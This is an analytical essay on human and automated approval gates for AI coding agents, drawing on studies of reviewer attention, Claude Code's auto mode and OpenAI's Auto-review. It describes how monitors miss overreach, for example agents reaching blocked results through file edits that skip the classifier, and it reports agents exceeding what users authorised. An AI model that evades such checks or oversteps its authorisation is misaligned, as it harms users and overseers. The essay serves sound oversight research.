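In Besanson's design, the gate denies a purchase order if no manager rules on it within ten minutes. A timeout also ends the agent's run, whereas the agent can try another plan after a manager's refusal. The argument for denying is that allowing actions on timeout would remove the check whenever reviewers were busiest. An attacker could also flood the queue with requests and wait for the timeout.

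Amazon's advice to customers of its cloud business, AWS, mostly agrees with Besanson about an agent's own actions. When a reviewer does not respond, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends alerting a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back on something safe, "typically blocking the operation". Amazon is more lenient about changes that people make to an agent, such as a new prompt or tool. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* allows automatic approval of low-risk changes when the approver does not respond, and sends riskier ones to a backup approver. Its reason is that people may bypass or drop a change that has waited for days.

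Blocking the maintenance agent's action is not always safe. When the time for a review runs out, the company can only run the action or refuse it. On average, running it costs *pH* and refusing it costs (1 − *p*)*R*, where *R* is the cost of refusing a sound action. Running is cheaper when *p* is below *R*/(*H* + *R*). For an urgent patch, *R* is $5,000, ten times the earlier figure for a routine one.

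| Action | *R* | *H* | Run on timeout if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine patch | $500 | $10,000 | 4.8% |
| Urgent patch | $5,000 | $10,000 | 33% |
| Deleting data with no backup | $1 | $100,000 | 0.001% |

An urgent patch has a 5% chance of causing harm, just above its escalation threshold of 4.4%, so the gate should send it to the reviewer. If the reviewer doesn't answer, running the patch costs $500 on average and refusing it costs $4,750. Refusing by default would therefore be a mistake for the patch, though it is clearly right for the deletion. The default should depend on what refusal costs as well as how risky the action is, but Amazon's division into low-risk and higher-risk changes accounts only for risk.

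Besanson's objection still has force, because the 5% figure is only an estimate. An attacker who could disguise malicious software as an urgent patch would send it at three in the morning. The company could limit the exception to patches from known suppliers, try a backup reviewer first, and install the patch on one server before the rest. It could also take the exposed server offline until someone is awake, as the Dutch cybersecurity agency did with its website during the PHP emergency. It should also count the urgent patches that run on timeout, to check that people are still reviewing most of them.

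### Several agents, one person

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that, while an action waits for a person's answer, the agent carry on with every step that doesn't depend on that action. Once the answer arrives, the system should check the dependent steps against current conditions before running them, since those conditions may have changed during the wait.

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang study how several agents should share one person's attention when each lacks a piece of information. An agent buying supplies, for example, may not know the latest acceptable delivery date. In each period, an agent can search old records for the answer, do other work, or send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. If the agent finds the answer before the person replies, it withdraws the question.

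Each failed search makes it less likely that the records hold the answer. If they hold it with probability *p*, and each search would then find it with probability *α*, the chance that the next search succeeds after *k* failures is

*pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*)

An agent can search a set number of times before it asks a person. If it has nothing else to do, it may also gain by continuing to search after asking, whenever the person is away. In one example, with *p* at 60% and *α* at 50%, the agent should keep searching until five attempts have failed. If interrupting the person does little harm, it should send its question before the first search.

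Wang, Liu and Wang show that an agent should sometimes ask a person sooner when it has other work to do. An agent with nothing else to do would be idle while it waited for an answer, so it may as well search the records first. If it still has prices to add up, it can do that while it waits, whereas searching first would delay the sums. In their example, when the records have a 50% chance of holding the answer, adding one unit of other work changes the best first move from searching to asking. This raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. An agent that asks often is therefore not necessarily using people's time badly.

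The order in which the person answers questions also matters. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no score based on one task alone always gives the best order. Suppose task A is urgent and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself, while task B is less urgent and its agent has only a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. Now add task C, which only the person can resolve. The person should then answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and free the person for C. Starting with B instead of A reduces the total penalty modestly, from 7.65 to 7.36.

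Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, so Wang, Liu and Wang solve each task alone and then each pair. The extra cost when two tasks share a person, compared with having one each, becomes a price for that person's attention. They tested this policy on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each:

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
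| Price each pair of tasks | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| Plan each task as if it had its own person | 1.2% | 21% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 31% | 236% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43% | 138% |
| Always ask, in random order | 59% | 331% |

Planning each task sensibly brings most of the benefit. Also accounting for the tasks sharing one person saves only another 1.1% on average with three or four tasks, but 12% with 48. In a smaller trial, language models did the buying tasks themselves. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, putting a price on the person's attention saved an average of 11% compared with planning each task separately, but this trial covered only ten sets of tasks and the results varied widely.

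The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the system knows how often the person is available. It also covers only requests for missing information, not requests for permission. An agent can look up a delivery date itself, but it has to ask someone for approval. The advice to ask early and keep working applies to both kinds of request.

### What are fewer interruptions worth?

Claude Code usage provides some evidence of the effects of waiting outside these models. In August 2026, Anthropic began to make auto mode, its alternative to permission prompts, the default setting. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that adopters on Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed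 changes to a shared code base).

Part of the benefit probably comes from work that people would not otherwise have started. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, told Vorwerck about an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If it had needed approval at 10:30 p.m., the agent would probably have waited until morning. The engineer usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed.

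The 25% figure comes from comparing people who chose auto mode with people who did not, and the two groups probably differed already. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. If experienced users are also more likely to adopt auto mode, they might have submitted more pull requests without it. Teams with good automated tests may also find it easier to trust an agent and to finish work quickly. Anthropic, which sells the product, does not say whether it adjusted for such differences.

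Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of output, because someone still has to review them. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, faster drafting can move the queue to a later stage. A fairer test would switch the default for randomly chosen teams and count the changes still in use months later, along with the hours people spent reviewing and repairing them.

Even enthusiastic users choose to delay some actions so they can check them. The Nuro engineer approves each comment Claude writes on colleagues' code before it goes out. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto checks every step by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure, weighing the time saved against "how catastrophic that would be" if Claude made a mistake.

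## Do people catch dangerous actions when they must approve many?

Waiting for a reviewer is worthwhile only if the reviewer stops harmful actions. Anthropic measured how often people do so in an experiment published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Approving the command did no damage because the swap changed only the text on the screen.

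Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. That figure is the detection rate of the weak reviewer in the earlier patching example. Claude Code's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which gives this breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

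If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the automated check, the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous ones, barely more than the check alone. The testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because the danger in those was harder to see. A person who reviews only what an automated check has passed may therefore catch less than the testers' overall rate of 13.6%, unless seeing fewer requests makes them read more carefully.

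The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even early in a session, about 83% approved the dangerous command, so repetition within a session explains only a small part of the failure. If every tester had done as well as those early in a session, about 179 would have refused instead of 143. The rate may also have fallen partly because less careful testers were more common after 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get through more prompts and Anthropic does not say whether it timed the swap at random.

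### What the experiment leaves open

The testers were not working on their own systems and would have lost nothing by approving the deletion of a make-believe database. An engineer with access to a company's live servers might read more carefully. But the testers may also have looked better than people at work, because they knew that someone was evaluating them and the commands were clearly dangerous, while real ones can be subtle. We cannot tell from the experiment which of these effects is larger.

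Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% catch rate could mean that everyone catches about one in seven, or that one person in seven reads everything and the rest read nothing. The difference matters to a company choosing its reviewers, but telling the two possibilities apart would require showing each person several dangerous commands.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Someone who refused 13.6% of all commands at random would have caught as many dangerous ones. In ordinary use people refuse only about 3%, so the testers probably did better than chance, though not by much. Anthropic sells the automated check that did best in the comparison, but the finding about people is not controversial. Willison (2026), a software developer, wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's claims about attacks on agents, but accepts that asking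 people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe.

### Commands and plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and had earlier reported 93%. It thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click without reading. That may be true, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it. If 0.2% of actions are harmful, as in the earlier example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of all actions, and a reviewer who never reads the prompts would approve 100%.

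Users are much more critical of plans than of commands. Claude Code can describe how it intends to do a task before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. A plan comes once per task, in ordinary language, and the user knows better than anyone whether it is what they wanted. A command may be the hundredth that day, and judging it takes technical knowledge. The comparison suggests that people read what an agent shows them when they are able to judge it. It doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan, because they may reject plans only because they dislike the approach.

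The company with the maintenance agent could ask an engineer to approve the month's patching plan, including which servers come first and what happens if a patch fails. An automated check could then compare each command with the plan, since the agent may not follow it. The engineer would still need to see the few actions that could do serious or permanent harm. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

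For those few actions, the wording of the prompt matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine no matter what the script contains.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much fuller prompts help. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Often the harm was visible only from earlier steps. An agent might ask to send a file to an approved auditor, for instance, after filling it with raw invoice data that the user had said not to share. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

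| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

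Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information around the consequence seems to have helped further, but with 20 people per group, the difference could be due to chance. The fuller prompts also led people to refuse more harmless requests.

If these rates applied to routine patches, replacing the short description with the last version would raise the cost of wrongful refusals by about $29 per sound patch. It would also save about $31 for each percentage point of risk, so the change would be worthwhile for any patch with more than about a 0.9% chance of being bad. The rates would probably differ in practice, because few real requests are harmful. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

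### Why people stop reading

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. The 48% figure is hard to reconcile with the performance of Anthropic's testers. The two groups differ, but people probably also overestimate how carefully they read.

A third of the practitioners said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another said there were too many to go through. Deadlines can also lead people to skip review. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said they read none of it, tested the result and shipped it. For some, careful review removes the reason for using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

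In the survey, 77% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it fails when a dangerous action looks ordinary, like sending the file to the auditor.

Salerno and colleagues also warn that users may keep approving actions because they are tired or facing a deadline, rather than because they want to allow them. A tool that learned from these approvals could start automatically allowing actions the user never really considered.

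Rarity may cause misses even in people who are paying attention. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. Making the target rarer, with no other change, can raise the share of targets that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%. Earlier studies found similar patterns in novices, radiologists and airport security officers. In several experiments, the effect was stronger, or appeared only, when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, which also taught them how rare targets were.

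Reading a command is a different task from searching an X-ray, so these figures may not carry over. If the effect does carry over, lowering a gate's threshold will make it worse, because the extra actions the gate escalates will be mostly harmless and harmful ones will make up a smaller share of the queue.

One remedy is a seeded test, which places a known bad action among real requests to measure whether reviewers catch it. The action does nothing even if approved. Airports run similar tests by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that such tests can also improve detection. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. The students found more of the rare Ts when the researchers added 50 displays in which Ts were common and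 gave feedback after each of these.

However, in a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the added displays contained it. Adding dangerous deletions to the maintenance agent's queue might therefore make reviewers better at noticing deletions, but not leaked passwords.

### Habit or justified trust?

Reading less can be reasonable if the agent has earned it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. They put each person's reviews in order, 11,429 in total over about seven months of 2025, and compared the earliest with the latest:

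| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The change looks smaller when each person's reviews are split in half, with approval rising from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers approved more in the second half, and 28% approved less. Even the final rate is far below the 97% for permission prompts, which again suggests that people are more critical of a whole piece of work than of a single command.

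Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, they may have been clearing a growing backlog, or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit. They favour habit under a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers with justified trust in the agents would approve more but inspect the code just as thoroughly.

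That argument is weak. Comments often point out faults, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers read every line. Inspecting less can also be rational when faults become rarer, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model.

The evidence for a backlog is mixed. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests that work was piling up. But slower reviews were not reliably more likely to end in approval. Exhaustion alone should also have made reviewers more lenient with human code, yet they became stricter with it over the same months, approving 37.8% in January and 29.1% in June.

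Justified trust is also an uncertain explanation. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, and the date made little difference, so improvements to the agents during 2025 are unlikely to fully explain the rise. But experience may have taught people which tasks to give an agent, which would improve the code they received. Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of that code. To separate justified trust from habit, researchers would need to count the faults found later in approved code, or use seeded tests. If experienced reviewers let more faults through, their trust was misplaced.

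Usage data from Claude Code suggests that some experienced users change how they supervise. Anthropic found that new users interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns (stretches of the agent's work) and experienced users in about 9%, even though they more often let it run without approvals. Experienced users may be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. But only some interruptions concern mistakes, and 17% of them happen because Claude is slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting is also too late if the agent has already done something irreversible.

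### How many requests can one reviewer handle?

If people read less closely as requests accumulate, escalating more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a detection rate that depends on *n*, the number of requests the reviewer has handled:

*d*(*n*) = max(*f*, 1 − *s* × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *C* is the reviewer's capacity, *s* is the reliability lost with each request beyond it, and *f* is the lowest level that reliability can reach. Turan sets *s* at 0.02 and *f* at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches all harmful actions up to the 25th request, 80% at the 35th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

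Turan applied the model to 125 possible actions by coding agents. Simple rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and a language model scored the rest. The gate escalated every action that scored above a threshold. A harmful action got through if the gate did not escalate it or if the tired reviewer missed it.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Harmful actions that get through at that share | Harmful actions that get through if the gate escalates everything |
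|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The reason is that each extra request makes the reviewer slightly worse at all the later ones. Suppose the reviewer is 80% reliable and 20 more requests will follow, each with a 10% chance of being harmful. Adding one more request now takes two percentage points off the detection rate for each of those 20, so the reviewer catches 0.04 fewer harmful requests on average. The extra request is worth sending only if its own risk is above 5%, because at 5% the reviewer would gain just 0.04 catches from it (80% of 5%). An extra case delayed the others in the last section's queueing models, whereas here it uses up attention that they need.

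Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The finding that the safest escalation rate is below 100% follows from that assumption, so it isn't evidence that real reviewers behave this way. The model also leaves out recovery after a break. The percentages in the table apply only to this set of actions, two-thirds of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or blocking. In ordinary work, where nearly every action is harmless, the safest escalation rate would probably be much lower.

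In a rough comparison with Turan's model, the detection rate of Anthropic's testers fell by about 70% over a session, close to the 80% fall that Turan assumes. But it started at 17%, which is already below the lowest level in Turan's model. If a gate escalated few enough actions to keep reviewers at 17%, and these included 60% of the harmful ones, reviewers would catch about 10% of all harmful actions. If the gate escalated everything and their detection rate fell to 5%, they would catch only 5%. Escalating fewer actions would therefore help, but about 90% of harmful actions would still get through.

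### Disagreement over what is risky

A detection rate has a clear meaning only if people agree on which actions are harmful. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The cautious reviewer called 45 of the actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

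These reviewers were simulations told to take different attitudes, so the score doesn't estimate how much real people disagree. Turan also chose many borderline actions, such as installing a software package. But a company that tried to measure its reviewers' detection rate on borderline cases would also face disagreement about which actions are dangerous. It would do better to test reviewers on actions that almost everyone considers dangerous, as Anthropic did.

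Real people's judgements also vary with the action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the tasks people had given it. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond their tasks.

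Fatigue is an unlikely explanation after so few prompts. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they had not requested but may have welcomed. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Yan counts both as overreach, so the 40% combines lapses of attention with actions that people may have been happy to allow. Excluding the phone call lowers the figure to 32%.

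Another 35 participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group blocked less overreach than the people who had no rules and decided on each action separately. The study cannot show why they approved so much. One reason is that they saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask".

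An "ask" rule is a less cautious compromise than it sounds, because it leaves the decision to a person answering a prompt, who may well approve. In Yan's simulation, every action that read private data went beyond the assigned tasks. A "never" rule would have stopped all of these actions without blocking any work people wanted, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

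## Can an automated check reduce both error and delay?

An automated check removes most of the delay. In *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model approved or blocked a coding agent's commands, with a median response time of about three seconds. A waiting patch cost $4 an hour in the earlier examples, so a three-second delay would cost about a third of a cent. Many checks can run at once, so a busy hour need not create a queue. It is harder to say whether such a check also makes fewer mistakes, and most of the evidence concerns Claude Code's auto mode.

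### How auto mode decides

Anthropic published the design of auto mode in March 2026. Reading, searching and edits inside the project skip the classifier, and so does anything the user has specifically allowed, such as a code formatter. Some users have set broader rules, such as allowing every command that starts with "python", which could do almost anything. Auto mode suspends these rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

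Everything else goes to the classifier, which reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. This prevents the agent from arguing for its own actions and keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. When Anthropic tried adding the omitted text, the classifier became worse at catching overreach. A version that read only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

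The classifier first gives a one-word answer, under instructions to lean towards blocking. Any action it allows runs immediately. If it flags an action, it processes the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. The slower check therefore delays only flagged actions.

If the second check also blocks the action, the agent has to look for a safer method instead of a way around the block. Claude Code brings in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

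### What is the second check worth?

Anthropic measured each stage on three sets of actions:

| Error | Sample | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign actions blocked | 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed | 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose the maintenance agent proposes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. The first check alone would block about 849 of the 9,990 good actions and miss an average of 0.66 dangerous ones. With both checks, the system would block about 40 good actions and miss an average of 1.7 dangerous ones. Adding the second check therefore blocks about 809 fewer good actions but misses about one more dangerous action, so it is worth adding unless missing a dangerous action does more harm than blocking about 780 good ones.

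Adding a second check is clearly worthwhile for routine patches. If the agent has no other way to fix the flaw, each wrongful refusal costs $500, so 780 of them would cost $390,000, compared with $10,000 for a bad patch. For deletions without a backup, a refusal costs $1 and a mistake costs $100,000, so the company should use the first check alone.

The answer is less obvious when a wrongly refused agent only has to retry. If a retry costs ten cents, 780 of them cost $78, and the first check alone would be better if a mistake cost more than that. But frequent blocks also bring back the interruptions that auto mode is meant to avoid. If 8.5% of good actions are blocked, an agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks and have to call a person after about 235 good actions, compared with about 5,000 at a rate of 0.4%.

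The figure of 780 also depends on the base rate of dangerous actions. If only one of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the second check would be worthwhile unless a miss did more harm than about 7,800 wrongful refusals. If 100 were dangerous, the figure would be about 77.

Even if the base rate were certain, 52 cases are too few for a precise answer. The difference between missing 6.6% and 17% is about five cases, so the data are consistent with a break-even point anywhere from roughly 400 to 1,800. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first check, so 6.6% may understate its true miss rate. The cases also leave out any danger that nobody noticed.

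A person would be a poor replacement for the second check. The first check would flag about 858 actions, and a reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need more than 70 hours. If the reviewer did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, almost nine of the ten dangerous actions would get through. A reviewer who knew that a machine had flagged the actions might be more careful, but would have to be far more careful to match the second check.

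Reducing false alarms also makes it worthwhile to check safer actions. If Anthropic's rates held for routine patches, the first check alone would be worth running only on patches with more than about a 0.45% chance of being bad, because it would wrongly block so many good ones. Adding the second check would lower that threshold to about 0.02%.

Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the full system had missed and found that, in most cases, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might then force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

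### Does auto mode prevent harm in real use?

Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

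These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show which mode is safer. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% would be 63 harmful sessions. If they flagged 3,000 auto mode sessions, 2.4% would be 72, nine more than in manual mode despite the lower percentage. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

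The users and their tasks may also have differed. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where serious harm is probably more likely no matter how commands are approved. A fair comparison would assign the mode at random and count serious harm across all sessions.

Outside testing has produced mostly good results, though Anthropic arranged it. The safety firm Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks in the second round were new to Anthropic. Auto mode caught about half of the new attacks that it would previously have missed, so the improvement did not come only from learning particular examples.

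Another firm, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks, so the models themselves accounted for nearly all of the resistance. The test therefore provides little evidence about how much protection auto mode adds.

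### What happens when the request is ambiguous?

The most worrying results come from ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine work on software infrastructure. Each made the user's goal clear but didn't fully specify the target, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. The requests led to 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

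Part of the problem was that 37% of the actions never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. An agent can often achieve the same result by editing a file as by running a command. For example, when the usual command-line tool was unavailable for a clean-up task, agents instead edited the files that recorded the system's state. Auto mode missed 93% of the overreach in those tasks.

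The classifier also performed badly on the 160 actions it did judge. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions (missing 70.3%) and 31.9% of the authorised ones, which is no better than blocking at random. A stricter or looser threshold would not fix this, because the classifier's answers did not separate the two groups.

Ji and colleagues do not think their results contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they used deliberately ambiguous requests, which are less common in ordinary work. The current classifier may also do better, because Anthropic has given it more information since the test in April 2026, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Even so, the failures resemble the misses that Anthropic found in its own system, where the classifier also misjudged what the user had authorised.

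### OpenAI's automatic review

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar system called Auto-review. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can edit files in chosen folders but cannot use the network. Commands that stay inside run freely. If Codex wants to go outside, a second agent decides whether it may. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

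| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, a person would have reviewed all 720 requests to leave the sandbox. At five minutes each, that would have taken 60 hours, compared with 15 minutes for the three requests that remain for human review. Most of the reduction in reviews comes from the sandbox, which exempts more than nine in ten actions from any review.

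Auto-review caught 90.3% of the synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. This figure is not directly comparable with auto mode's 83%, because the two companies used different cases, and Anthropic's were real. The false-alarm figures are not comparable either. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. If those users were approving prompts without checking them, as many people do, auto-review may have been right to refuse some of the remaining 0.9%, and some of the requests it approved may have been dangerous.

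Like auto mode, Auto-review misses harm inside the boundary. For example, Codex can delete a project's files without leaving the sandbox. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison partly because most of the harms in their tests would never have reached its reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands, and that it cannot be relied on to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions.

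OpenAI uses other controls alongside Auto-review. *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that allows expected websites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the user still has to approve Codex's requests to operate another application on the user's computer.

### Looking at what a command does

All these systems judge a command mainly by its text, but its effects may depend on the contents of other files. For example, "make clean" usually deletes temporary files. A file in the project determines what it deletes, and that file could include an instruction to delete the source code.

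Wu and colleagues built a check called Caper that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, disconnects it from the network and runs the command there. It then gives a language model a short report of what the command changed, which secrets it read and where it tried to connect. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

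To test it, they wrote 102 tasks in which an ordinary request leads the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They then gave the same approving model different amounts of evidence:

| Evidence | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
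| Also the effects that the model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also the effects that Caper observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Observing the effects reduced both kinds of error, whereas Anthropic's second check prevents false alarms but increases misses. Caper also added only about half a second of delay to each command it allowed. Prediction prevented slightly more harm than observation, but it left too much uncertainty for the model to approve the harmless twins.

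On the same tasks, auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% of the dangerous ones and blocked 3.9% of their harmless counterparts. On 682 other tasks whose dangers were less hidden, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. Auto mode also reduced the share of tasks the agent finished safely from 57.4% to 44.0%.

Wu and colleagues used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so those figures don't measure the product that Anthropic sells. They also ran the unguarded agent outside Claude Code, so the program may explain part of the difference. A fairer comparison kept the program and both models the same and changed only the method of approval. In that comparison, Caper reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0% on the 682 tasks, and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden damage.

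A company can test a patch on a copy of its server, but the check has to block or simulate anything that would leave the copy, such as a payment or an email, because the company can't take it back. A malicious program might also detect the test environment and do no harm until it runs on the real server. Caper's model reads some of the command's output, which could contain planted instructions. Anthropic hides this kind of output from its classifier for that reason. Wu and colleagues tell the model to treat the output only as evidence, but neither set of tasks includes an attacker who adapts to Caper.

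### Could users write the rules themselves?

People can also avoid constant prompts by making decisions in advance. Yan's study of a simulated day with an AI assistant had three groups. In the first, participants wrote rules; in the second, they decided every action; and in the third, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant.

| Method | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
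|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some and asks about the rest | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The person writes rules first | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules reduced the number of prompts but blocked the least overreach. Writing them took time, so participants who used rules did not reliably finish sooner than those who decided every action. The difference in overreach between the rules and the model could be due to chance, but the difference between the rules and deciding every action probably is not. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much overreach they had stopped.

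The screening model sent participants all seven actions that went beyond the assigned tasks and only three of the 11 that the tasks required. Participants then approved the seven extra actions 46% of the time. Blocking all ten actions instead of asking would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have prevented three necessary actions and some extras that people may have welcomed, such as the phone call to the airport.

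Most of Yan's participants wrote "ask" rules, which put off the decision. Programmers often make the opposite mistake of allowing too much. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and that many of those rules covered every program in a language such as Python. OpenAI found a "sizable minority" of Codex users doing the same.

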